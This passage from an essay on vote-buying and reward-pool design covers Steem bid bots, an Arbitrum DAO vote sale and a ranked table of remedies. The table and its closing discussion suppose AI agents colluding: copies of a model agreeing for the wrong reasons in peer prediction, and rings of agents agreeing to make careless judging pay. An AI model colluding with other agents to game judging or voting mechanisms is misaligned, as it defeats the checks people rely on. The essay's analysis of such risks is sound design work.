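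The price of a vote reflects what its owner loses by selling it, not what everyone else loses. A vote market can therefore harm the group, although in theory it could also be efficient, because votes go to whoever cares most about the result. Suppose a proposal would cost each of 100 voters $10 and bring one buyer $300. If each voter sees a 5% chance that their vote will decide the outcome, they expect to lose 50 cents by selling it. The buyer can then get 51 votes for about $26 and pass a proposal that costs the group $1,000. Buterin uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the rich soon control voting systems where vote-selling is legal.

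The Arbitrum sale fits this pattern. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) reports that a user paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the votes attached to $6.5 million worth of tokens. The votes helped a candidate win a committee seat that paid 66 ETH. The candidate may well have been suitable, since blocmates describes him as an expert in the field. But the votes sold for about 0.15% of the tokens' value, so the cost of buying the tokens themselves did not protect the election.

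The argument for efficiency is even weaker when votes divide a reward pool. A vote worth 100 brings an author 75 whether the post is good or bad. Authors will therefore pay about the same for it either way, and an auction doesn't favor the better posts. Authors who accept a loss for publicity do reveal how much they value readers, but they get most of their payment back from the pool.

The practical part of the argument is stronger. Yabapmatt was right that banning bots would not have stopped large holders from voting for themselves, and an open market is easier to study than a hidden one. But an open market needs rules too. A commenter who used bid bots and largely agreed with yabapmatt complained that some operators took payments without voting, or bid in their own auctions. Another asked what Steemit would look like if everybody delegated their stake to bots, which is still the best objection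 to treating the practice as harmless.

### Paying without a pool

A designer can avoid most of these problems by having the people who benefit pay directly. Nobody gains by paying themselves, whereas Steem users can take money from the reward pool by voting for themselves.

Steem's founders rejected this approach because readers rarely bother to tip. AI agents could reduce this problem, since they could pay a fraction of a cent for each useful page without interrupting their owners. This should work well when the seller can withhold the product until paid, as with a translation or code.

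Having readers pay authors directly works badly for posts that anyone can read. Suppose a post is worth one cent to each of 10,000 readers, or $100 in total. A reader who pays a dollar for it gets only a cent's worth of benefit. Buterin shows that subsidizing these payments lets people game the rewards again. If a reader can send the author a dollar by paying half a cent, with a fund covering the rest, the owner of 10,000 fake accounts can do the same for their own post and drain the fund. Any subsidy large enough to overcome free-riding is also large enough to attract fraud, unless the system can tell real supporters from fake ones.

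Advertising is easier to separate from the reward pool. A commenter under *On Voting Bots* proposed that authors should buy a higher place on the trending page by destroying STEEM. Unlike bid-bot customers, they would get none of it back as a reward. Steemit already had a version of this, but it listed promoted posts on a separate page that the commenter thought no sensible person would visit.

### Which remedies have the best support

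The order in this table is a judgment. It gives most weight to proofs and tests that allow for participants who cooperate to cheat.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spot checks by trusted judges | Gao and colleagues' proof and three years of classroom use | Trusted judges may not keep up with the volume |
| 2 | Direct payment by beneficiaries | Paying oneself earns nothing | It underpays for work that anyone can use free |
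| 3 | Secret ballots with blurred totals | Breckenridge and colleagues' simulation on real votes | Agents may be able to prove how they will vote |
| 4 | Peer prediction | Qiu and colleagues' tests on language models | Copies of a model may agree for the wrong reasons |
| 5 | Free downvotes | A rise in downvoting on Steem in 2019 | Retaliation, and loss of interest |
| 6 | Proof of personhood and agent identifiers | Arithmetic showing what fake identities can gain | Owners can still make deals or sell their votes |
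| 7 | Several groups to approve rule changes | Arguments and a few cases | Slow response to new tricks |

Peer prediction is the only remedy here with controlled tests on language models, but it ranks below secret ballots because its theory doesn't cover collusion, the main problem on Steem, and the results on collusion are still preliminary. Gao and colleagues' proof also gives reason to expect peer prediction to fail when judges share an easy way to agree. Spot checks rank first, although their best test involved students, because the incentives they create don't depend on what other judges do. A ring of agents therefore can't make careless judging worthwhile simply by agreeing.
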